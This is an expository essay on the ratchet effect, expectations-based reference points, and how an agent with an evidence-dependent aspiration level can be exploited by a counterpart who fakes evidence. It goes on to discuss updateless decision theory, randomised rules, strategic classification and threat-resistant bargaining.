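Soviet factory managers could influence their own future targets. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar) describes how a factory that met or exceeded its target received a higher one in later years, which gave its manager a reason to hold back. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models this choice over many periods, with the manager weighing the reward for better performance now against more ambitious targets later. Economists call the resulting loss of effort the ratchet effect.

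A simple calculation shows how large the loss can be. Suppose a worker receives $10 for each unit above the target and loses $10 for each unit below it. Every year the target moves a fraction *k* of the way towards the latest output. One extra unit this year earns $10, but it raises next year's target by *k*, the following year's by *k*(1 − *k*), and so on. If the worker values money a year from now at δ times its present value and expects to keep the job indefinitely, the extra unit is worth

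$10 × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ + *k*δ).

With δ at 0.9 and the target moving halfway each year, this comes to $1.82. A worker for whom an extra unit costs $5 of effort would produce it if the target were fixed, but not under this rule. If the target moved only a tenth of the way, the extra unit would be worth $5.26 and the worker would barely find it worthwhile.

The rule in this calculation is fixed in advance and the employer follows it faithfully. The worker still holds back, because producing less leads to an easier target. Committing to a rule removes the problem only if the rule doesn't depend on the worker's own output. Then each extra unit is worth the full $10, but the employer ignores evidence about what is feasible, like an agent with a frozen threshold. The employer could instead base each worker's target on the output of other workers doing the same job. The target would then respond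 to evidence that the worker doesn't control, unless the workers agreed to slow down together.

Usually the employer can't even commit to following a rule. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, analyse a planner who revises a firm's incentives in the light of its performance and can't commit to a revision procedure. Firms respond by underproducing. Full commitment can't make the planner worse off ex ante, because it could commit to the revisions it would have made anyway. It could also, for example, promise that a firm that reveals its capacity will keep its present terms. But once the planner knows the capacity, it would rather raise the target, so the planner, rather than the firm, needs the willpower to follow the plan.

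Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that full commitment is rare between private parties too, because contracts are costly to write and people often can't foresee the contingencies. A contingent aspiration rule has the same problems.

A target-setter that cannot commit may never learn the agent's private information. In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, a firm can commit only to short-term contracts with a worker who knows his own productivity. If both are very patient and the firm initially thinks high productivity is unlikely, it offers every type of worker the same contract and learns nothing. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2024) consider several workers who can see whether the firm keeps its promises to the others. If it breaks a promise, they stop revealing information. When everyone is sufficiently patient, the workers reveal their information either never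 or one after another, depending on conditions the paper specifies. A reputation for keeping promises can therefore partly substitute for formal commitment.

Competition may also help. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments, but labour-market competition nearly eliminated them, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer) uses a model to show that earlier statistical tests can detect a ratchet effect where none exists. It recommends instead examining how past performance changes the difficulty managers perceive in their targets.

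### Thresholds that follow the plan

In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006), people's own plans set the threshold, whereas a worker's target rises only if an employer raises it. A person's reference point, which separates gains from losses, is what she recently expected to happen. She cares about both what she consumes and how it compares with the reference point, and a loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain, where λ is greater than 1.

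Dean (2022), in *Where Do Reference Points Come From?*, illustrates this with a pair of earmuffs worth 1 to a shopper. His simplified version counts only gains and losses. Let the price be 0.8 and λ be 2. If she expects to buy the earmuffs, buying them feels like neither a gain nor a loss. Leaving without them would save 0.8 but cost her earmuffs she was counting on, for a total of

0.8 − 2 × 1 = −1.2,

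so she buys. If she expects not to buy, buying would mean a gain of 1 and an unexpected expense, for a total of

1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6,

so she doesn't. Both expectations confirm themselves. The same is true at any price between 1/λ and λ, which here means between 0.5 and 2.

Kőszegi and Rabin call a self-confirming plan a personal equilibrium. The plan must be credible, meaning that the person would want to carry it out in every situation she might face, given the expectations it creates. Sarver (2024), in *Expectations-Based Reference Points*, stresses that this requirement limits which plans she can make but doesn't identify the best one. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that she picks the credible plan with the highest expected utility, including the ordinary value of what she consumes. If she knows the price in advance, she buys when it is below 1, just as someone without a reference point would.

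When the price is uncertain, the plan she would most like to make may not be credible. In one of Kőszegi and Rabin's examples, a pair of shoes worth 1 is equally likely to cost nothing or ½. The table shows the case in which gains count as much as consumption and λ is 9, an extreme value that makes the conflict easy to see.

| Plan | Expected utility if she follows it | Is it credible? |
|---|---|---|
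| Never buy | 0 | No: she would take free shoes |
| Buy only if the shoes are free | −1.5 | No: she would also buy at ½ |
| Buy at either price | −0.25 | Yes |

She would be better off if she could plan never to buy. But she knows she will take the shoes if they turn out to be free, so she has to expect to get them at least half the time. This expectation makes leaving without them so painful that she also buys at a price of ½. When she pays that price, she suffers from having hoped to pay nothing. Sarver observes that a shopper in this position may prefer to stay at home.

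Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, extend the credibility requirement to many periods. The person reasons backwards from the last period, and at each step keeps only the plans that she would then want to carry out and whose continuations are themselves credible. Their main application is a person who divides a known amount of wealth between two periods. The best committed plan is to spend half in each. But news about present spending affects her more strongly than news about future spending, which counts only γ times as much, with γ below 1. Having planned to spend half, she may enjoy surprising herself with a little more now by more than she regrets having less later. If γ is at least 1/λ, she resists the temptation. Otherwise her plan has to satisfy

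(1 + η) *m*′(*c*<sub>1</sub>) = (1 + γηλ) *m*′(*c*<sub>2</sub>),

where *m*′ is the value of a little extra spending, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the amounts spent in the two periods, and η is the weight of gains relative to consumption. For example, if *m* is logarithmic, η is 1, λ is 2 and γ is ¼, she spends about 57 of every 100 in the first period and 43 in the second. Because she expects to overspend, it doesn't even come as a pleasant surprise.

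Uncertainty about wealth can make this worse. If γ lies between 1/λ and 1, she keeps to an equal split whenever she knows her wealth in advance. But if her wealth varies enough and she learns it only in the first period, she overspends at every level of wealth. A definite plan deters overspending because falling short of it later is a definite loss. When she already expects that future spending may be high or low, a small reduction is no longer such a clear loss. A target that depends on events may therefore restrain a person less than a single number, even if both are credible.

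For some purposes, a target based on expectations works better than a fixed one. In their earlier paper, Kőszegi and Rabin apply their model to taxi drivers who seem to stop work once they have earned enough for the day. A driver with a fixed target of $200 would stop earlier on a holiday, when fares are plentiful. A driver who expects to earn $300 on holidays has a target near $300, so she doesn't stop early just because it is a holiday. She may still go home early if her morning is unexpectedly good.

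The experimental evidence is mixed. In one study Dean reviews, people who had received a mug were less willing to trade it when they expected to have to keep it, but another study found the opposite. A later study by Goette and colleagues, also in his review, suggests that the effect differs between people. When participants faced an even chance of a forced exchange, the share willing to trade rose from 33% to 49% among those averse to losses but fell from 43% to 18% among those who weighted gains more heavily.

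Full commitment doesn't always improve matters when a plan sets its own threshold. Sarver discusses people who make a binding choice early enough for it to become their reference point. Suppose such a person can have a free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.1, gains again count as much as consumption, and λ is 3. If she commits to taking the ticket, her expected utility is

10 + 9 − 27 = −8,

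where 10 is the expected prize, 9 comes from possible gains and −27 from possible losses. If she commits to refusing it, she expects nothing and gets 0. So she refuses, although with either reference point held fixed she would be better off with the ticket. She has in effect paid for a lenient assessor by giving up the chance of a prize. Perhaps that is reasonable if disappointment is a real cost to her, but an artificial agent whose satisfaction is only a device for producing good results has no such excuse. Without a binding commitment she couldn't carry out the refusal, because someone who expects nothing would gladly take the ticket when it was offered.

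## Choosing the rule first when another party can fake the evidence

When an agent's aspiration level depends on evidence, the other side of a bargain can lower it by faking that evidence. For example, if a company's employees ask for less after a bad year, the company has a reason to make a good year look bad. Similarly, a worker whose target follows his output can make next year's target easier by producing less this year.

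### Pleading poverty

In this invented example, an agent and a counterpart have a surplus to divide, either 100 (rich) or 40 (poor) with equal probability. The counterpart knows the size of the surplus, while the agent sees only evidence of it. The agent's aspiration level is the amount it insists on. If the surplus covers that amount, the counterpart concedes it and keeps the rest. Otherwise neither side gets anything. The counterpart also knows the agent's rule.

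Suppose first that the evidence is honest. An agent with its level frozen at 40 always gets 40. With the level frozen at 100, it gets 100 from a rich surplus and nothing from a poor one, which averages 50. The contingent rule "100 if rich, 40 if poor" takes the whole surplus each time and earns

½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70.

Now suppose the counterpart can make a rich surplus look poor at a cost of *c*. When the surplus is rich and the counterpart is honest, the agent takes all 100. If the counterpart makes it look poor, the agent insists on only 40 and the counterpart keeps 60 − *c*, so it fakes the evidence whenever *c* is below 60. The agent then sees "poor" evidence every time and earns 40, which is less than the 50 it would earn by ignoring the evidence and insisting on 100.

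The agent chose this rule in advance and followed it faithfully, but the rule itself gives the counterpart a reason to corrupt the evidence.

### Judging the whole map

In 2009 Wei Dai proposed a way of reasoning for cases where others respond to what an agent would do. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one with the best policy, or mapping from observations to actions, judged by the beliefs it held before observing anything. The agent picks that policy and takes the action it prescribes for what the agent observes.

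The standard test case is counterfactual mugging. In the version in Dai's original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent has $100 and a very reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $100. But if the predictions are always right, a policy of paying leaves the agent with an average of

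½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050,

and a policy of refusing leaves it with $100. An updateless agent pays.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a map *f* as

EU(*f*) = Σ<sub>*E*</sub> M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*),

where *E* is a possible history of the world, U(*E*) is its value and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the map with the highest value, and on receiving input *X* it returns *f*(*X*).

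For the agent dividing a surplus, the map outputs aspiration levels, and U is the amount the agent ends up with. The formula differs from the sum the whole-history agent used to score its policies only in that *f* appears inside M, because the counterpart knows the map and takes it into account when deciding whether to fake the evidence. Nothing the whole-history agent did affected the probabilities of the notices.

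Dai's first version looked for the best output for the input it received, rather than comparing whole maps. Dai assumed that this would produce the best map. *UDT1.01*, a later introduction to the subject, quotes his correction and explains the problem. The agent's possible selves, each seeing something different, are like players in a game who share one goal. Each may be doing the best it can given what the others do, even though all of them would do better if they changed together. The surplus example has this problem if *c* is 30 and the agent can use only the levels 40 and 100.

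| Level after "rich" evidence | Level after "poor" evidence | Does the counterpart fake? | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | No | 40 |
| 100 | 40 | Yes | 40 |
| 40 | 100 | No | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | No | 50 |

An agent that starts in the first row and changes one entry at a time never gains. Raising the level after "rich" evidence only leads the other party to fake the evidence, and raising it after "poor" evidence loses the surplus in the poor case. Changing both entries at once brings in 50. Dai's corrected version, usually called UDT1.1, compares complete maps, so it finds the last row.

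### Giving way some of the time

The agent can do better still by randomising. Let it insist on 100 after "rich" evidence. After "poor" evidence, let it insist on 40 with probability *p* and on 100 otherwise. A counterpart that fakes poverty now gains 60*p* on average and pays *c*, so faking brings no profit if *p* is at most *c*/60. (At exactly *c*/60 the counterpart is indifferent. Assume that it is then honest, since a slightly lower *p* would give it a reason to be.)

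With *p* at *c*/60, the agent gets 100 from a rich surplus and an average of 40 × *c*/60 from a poor one. Its overall average is

½ × 100 + ½ × 40 × *c*/60 = 50 + *c*/3.

If *c* is 30, it gives way half the time and earns 60.

If *p* is higher than *c*/60, the counterpart always fakes. The agent then averages 40*p* from a poor surplus and 100 − 60*p* from a rich one, or 50 − 10*p* overall. With *c* at 30, its average earnings rise steadily to 60 as *p* approaches ½, then drop to 45 just above ½. An agent that is unsure of *c* should err towards giving way less often. Giving way 40% of the time lowers its average by only 2 and still deters faking whenever *c* is at least 24. A designer who considers an average of 55 good enough can set *p* at ¼, which deters faking whenever *c* is at least 15.

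A rule can also remove the incentive to fake without randomising, by asking for less when the evidence indicates a rich surplus. Under "70 if rich, 40 if poor", a counterpart with a rich surplus keeps 30 by being honest and 60 − 30 = 30 by faking, so it has no reason to fake. The agent earns 55. In general, this approach yields 40 + *c*/2, which is less than the randomised rule's 50 + *c*/3 for any *c* below 60. It yields more than the randomised rule if the probability of a poor surplus is above 0.6, because insisting on 100 then wastes too many poor surpluses.

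Both rules respond less to the evidence than would be best if it were honest. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, derive a general result of this kind. Their designer might be a bank that wants to match each loan to a borrower's true quality η but sees only a credit score *x*, which borrowers can improve by opening or closing accounts. The bank's rule gives the score a weight β, and borrowers respond by raising it to

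*x* = η + *m*β*γ*,

where γ is a borrower's skill at gaming and *m* measures how easy scores are to manipulate. The more weight the bank gives the score, the less the score reveals about quality.

If *m* and both variances are 1, and quality and gaming skill are uncorrelated, the bank's average squared error is (1 − β)<sup>2</sup> + β<sup>4</sup>. A naive bank estimates β from scores that nobody has gamed, sets it at 1, and gets an error of 1, which is as bad as ignoring the scores. If it keeps re-estimating as borrowers adapt, it may settle at 0.68, where the rule fits the data that the rule itself produces. The error is then about 0.32. The best choice is 0.59, with an error of about 0.29. Lowering β slightly from 0.68 makes the bank underuse the score, but this adds less error than the drop in gaming removes. Once the bank has adopted 0.59, however, re-estimating from the new data would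 give 0.74, so it must commit to keeping 0.59. As manipulation becomes easier, the best weight falls towards zero.

Two papers support randomising the rules used to classify people. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) weighs the efficiency a random rule loses against what it gains when the people it classifies behave better. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives conditions under which the best random rule outperforms the best deterministic one, but adds that existing regulations may restrict random rules in some areas.

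Another approach is to raise *c*. Courts do this by demanding proof and punishing fraud, but honest people then have to pay for proof too. In *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) study claims on an estate too small to satisfy everyone. They prove that a rule for dividing it leads to truthful claims if and only if each extra dollar of false claim costs at least the most it could bring in, and each extra dollar of true claim costs no more than the least it could bring in. The usual rule, which divides the estate in proportion to the claims, fails if honest proof costs anything. For two claimants, the rule that tolerates the widest range of costs comes from the Talmud. It gives each claimant whatever the other doesn't claim and splits the rest equally.

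Costly proof would also hurt the agent dividing the surplus. A counterpart with a poor surplus wouldn't pay even 1 to prove it, because the agent would still take the full 40. Suppose proving it honestly costs 6 and faking the proof costs 30. The agent could respond to proof by insisting on only 25, but do this only 40% of the time. On average, an honest counterpart would then recover its 6, a dishonest one would gain 0.4 × 75 − 30 = 0, and the agent would earn 55 instead of 60.

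Deterring every fake isn't always worthwhile. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) cites Lacker and Weinberg's 1989 result that contracts that prevent falsification may do worse than those that induce it. Suppose half of all counterparties can fake poverty for 5 and the other half can't fake it at all. To deter the first group, the agent may give way only one time in twelve, and it earns 51.7. If it always believes "poor" evidence, it loses 60 to each faker but no longer wastes any surplus from deals with poor counterparties, and it earns 55.

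### Where the agent needs commitment

When the randomised rule works, nobody fakes, so all "poor" evidence is true. With *c* at 30, the agent still insists on 100 in half of the cases where it sees such evidence, and gets nothing although it knows that 40 is available. If it always accepted 40 and nobody expected it to, its average would rise from 60 to 70. But once counterparts learned this, they would start faking and its average would fall to 40.

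An agent that judges each choice by what it can still get needs resolute choice here, which faces all the difficulties that Gustafsson raises. An updateless agent compares maps by their value under the prior, so the map that always gives way still scores 40 after the evidence arrives.

Without commitment, the two sides can settle only where neither gains by changing its behaviour. The agent gives way with the same probability as before, *c*/60, but the counterpart fakes a rich surplus two times in three. The agent then earns 50 whether it gives way or insists. Commitment is therefore worth *c*/3 to the agent, which equals the average amount the counterpart spends on faking without it (½ × ⅔ × *c*).

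The case is different if the rate of faking doesn't depend on the rule. Suppose a faulty instrument makes a fraction *f* of rich surpluses look poor. When the agent sees "poor" evidence, the probability that the surplus is really rich is *f*/(1 + *f*). Insisting on 100 then yields 100*f*/(1 + *f*) on average and giving way yields 40, so the agent should give way if *f* is below ⅔. Judged ex ante, the rule "100 if rich, 40 if poor" earns

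½ × 40 + ½ × [40*f* + 100(1 − *f*)] = 70 − 30*f*,

compared with 50 for always insisting on 100. The switch again comes at ⅔. Ex ante and ex post advice agree, because the agent can settle each case separately, as the investor did for each rate of inflation.

One reply to Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* questions whether dynamic consistency favours commitment at all. A sophisticated agent reasons backwards, so it never makes a plan that it will abandon. It is therefore dynamically consistent even though it would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Dai suggests a stricter test: whether an agent that could rewrite itself to use any decision theory would keep its own. The sophisticated agent fails this test because, before the coin toss, it would rewrite itself to pay. For the same reason, an agent that expects to earn 50 from the surplus without commitment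 would rewrite itself to follow the randomised rule and earn 60.

### Does an updateless agent learn?

Dai's post includes an example in which the agent learns normally, although the name suggests that it ignores evidence. An urn holds five red and five white balls. As each ball leaves the urn, the agent must state the probability that it will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores the answers. The map with the best average score gives the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. An agent that follows this map makes the same predictions as one that updates its beliefs after every draw. Likewise, with honest evidence about the surplus, the best map is "100 if rich, 40 if poor".

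The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to Soto, defines learning for an updateless agent as reacting to new information the way its past self would want. In his view, such an agent never needs to stay ignorant of anything, because information can't make it act against its earlier interests.

Soto agrees, and says that his objection already assumes this. The agent has to decide beforehand which of its future actions will depend on which information. More dependence lets it respond better in some situations but exposes it to exploitation in others, and no rule for choosing how much dependence to allow works for every prior. In the surplus example, *p* measures the dependence. At 0 the agent ignores the evidence, and at 1 it believes everything. The right value is *c*/60, which the agent can calculate only if it knows *c*.

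A mistaken prior can be expensive. Suppose that nine surpluses in ten are poor, but the agent chose its rule in the belief that half of them are. With *p* at ½ it earns

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28,

although a level frozen at 40 would have earned 40. The agent could have included a clause in its rule to lower *p* or raise it according to the record of past bargains. But a counterpart who expects to meet the agent again may then fake poverty at a loss to influence the record, much as buyers reject a low price to teach a seller that they won't pay more.

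Evidence about *c* has the same problem. If a counterpart who can fake for 10 convinces the agent that faking costs 60, the agent will believe all "poor" evidence and earn 40. Soto argues more generally that a procedure for deciding which information to use must either depend on the information, which leaves it open to manipulation, or ignore it, which makes the procedure itself updateless. He allows that practical solutions may work well for the priors agents actually have, even if none works for all priors.

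*UDT1.01* similarly objects to how much the prior has to contain. With two possible observations and two actions at each of five steps, the agent might have to act in 31 situations, so there are 2<sup>31</sup> (more than two billion) maps from situations to actions. The agent must know how the world would respond to each map. An ordinary learner acquires such knowledge along the way, but descriptions of updateless agents assume it from the start without explaining where it came from. No method can do well in every conceivable world either, because for each policy there could be a world that rewards it and punishes all others. The post concludes that progress requires narrower assumptions about what the world is like.

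### When to choose the rule

An agent with limited computing time doesn't have a complete prior at any definite moment. Its beliefs improve as it thinks, so it must choose when to fix its policy. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski proposes a method based on a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses its early beliefs to select a policy for acting on the beliefs the inductor will have after a longer run.

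In one of Demski's examples, the coin in counterfactual mugging is a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. An agent that chooses its policy before it can work out the digit chooses to pay, but one that chooses later already knows it has lost and refuses. Choosing earlier would protect the agent in more such cases, but its early beliefs are cruder and it takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies.

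Demski calls the method a dirty trick. It works if the agent chooses after its beliefs have become sensible and before it learns the information it should not react to, but he has no principled way to find that moment. The agent is also locked into the policy it chooses. That policy may be clever enough to have the agent work out what better policies would do and copy them, but nothing guarantees this. One commenter suggested adding stages, so that a very early choice determines how to make a slightly later one, and so on. Soto replied that each stage adds protection but also gives more power to the earliest and most foolish version of the agent.

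In the surplus example, the designer should first study how often surpluses are poor and what faking costs, using sources that the counterpart doesn't control, and then fix *p* before seeing the evidence in any particular bargain.

Another commenter on Soto's essay would have an agent update on its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent is never worse off for thinking clearly, though it would lose some money in Demski's version of the mugging. Soto doubts that the two can be sharply separated. He also worries that other agents will exploit an agent that always reacts to what it works out about them.

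### What the counterpart can see, and who commits first

The case for firmness also depends on whether the counterpart can tell what the agent's rule is. Let *v* be the probability that it can, keep *c* at 30, and suppose that a counterpart who can't tell assumes the randomised rule and so doesn't fake. An agent that always believes "poor" evidence earns 40 if the counterpart can tell and 70 if not, an average of 70 − 30*v*. This beats the 60 from the randomised rule if *v* is below ⅓. An updateless agent would then choose to always believe "poor" evidence too. But if many agents did so, counterparts would learn to expect this and start faking even when they couldn't tell what the rule was.

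The counterpart might also commit first, for example to never conceding more than 40, whatever the surplus. An agent that adapts to this accepts 40 every time, and the counterpart keeps 60 of each rich surplus. An agent that sticks to the randomised rule gets nothing from a rich surplus and averages 10 overall. The counterpart risks nothing by trying, because the agent would otherwise have taken the whole 100. If the agent had settled for 90, the counterpart would have had 10 to lose.

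*How to Give in to Threats without incentivizing them* presents a response that Yudkowsky devised for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose there are 12 units and the responder considers 6 each to be fair. If the proposer wants to keep 7, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7, so the proposer expects slightly less than 6. If the proposer wants to keep 8, the probability is a little further below 6/8. Asking for more than the fair share therefore lowers the proposer's expected amount, but the two sides still reach a deal most of the time. If both sides know the surplus is 100 and the fair share is 50, the responder accepts an offer of 40 with a probability just under 5/6.

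Like the agent that gives way with probability *c*/60, the responder gives in just rarely enough to make the other side's trick unprofitable. This requires knowing the other side's payoffs, and the responder can lose out if the proposer can make another offer. In a game with 10 units, a proposer could ask for 9, which the responder accepts about half the time, and offer an even split if the responder refuses, for an average of about 7. The post's author suggests that the responder reject all early offers from such a proposer and apply the rule only to a final one.

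Dai raises a deeper problem in the comments. A driver swerves to avoid a boulder because the boulder won't respond to the driver's policy, so other agents have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders. The author replies that an agent shouldn't yield to a boulder that someone created to make it yield. But the agent would then need to know why the boulder is there, and someone may have faked that evidence too.

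Another commenter points out that the threatener and the target are in the same position, since each wants a policy that doesn't depend on the other's, so that the other has to adapt. If both commit before learning about each other, they may carry out policies that leave both with nothing, as happens with a rich surplus when one side will accept only 100 and the other will concede only 40. Soto expects this danger to persist between agents that start from different priors or different ideas of fairness. He says Yudkowsky believes sufficiently intelligent agents would find a way to coordinate, and replies that some tasks get harder as the players improve. For example, getting better at Go helps a player beat humans but doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of itself.
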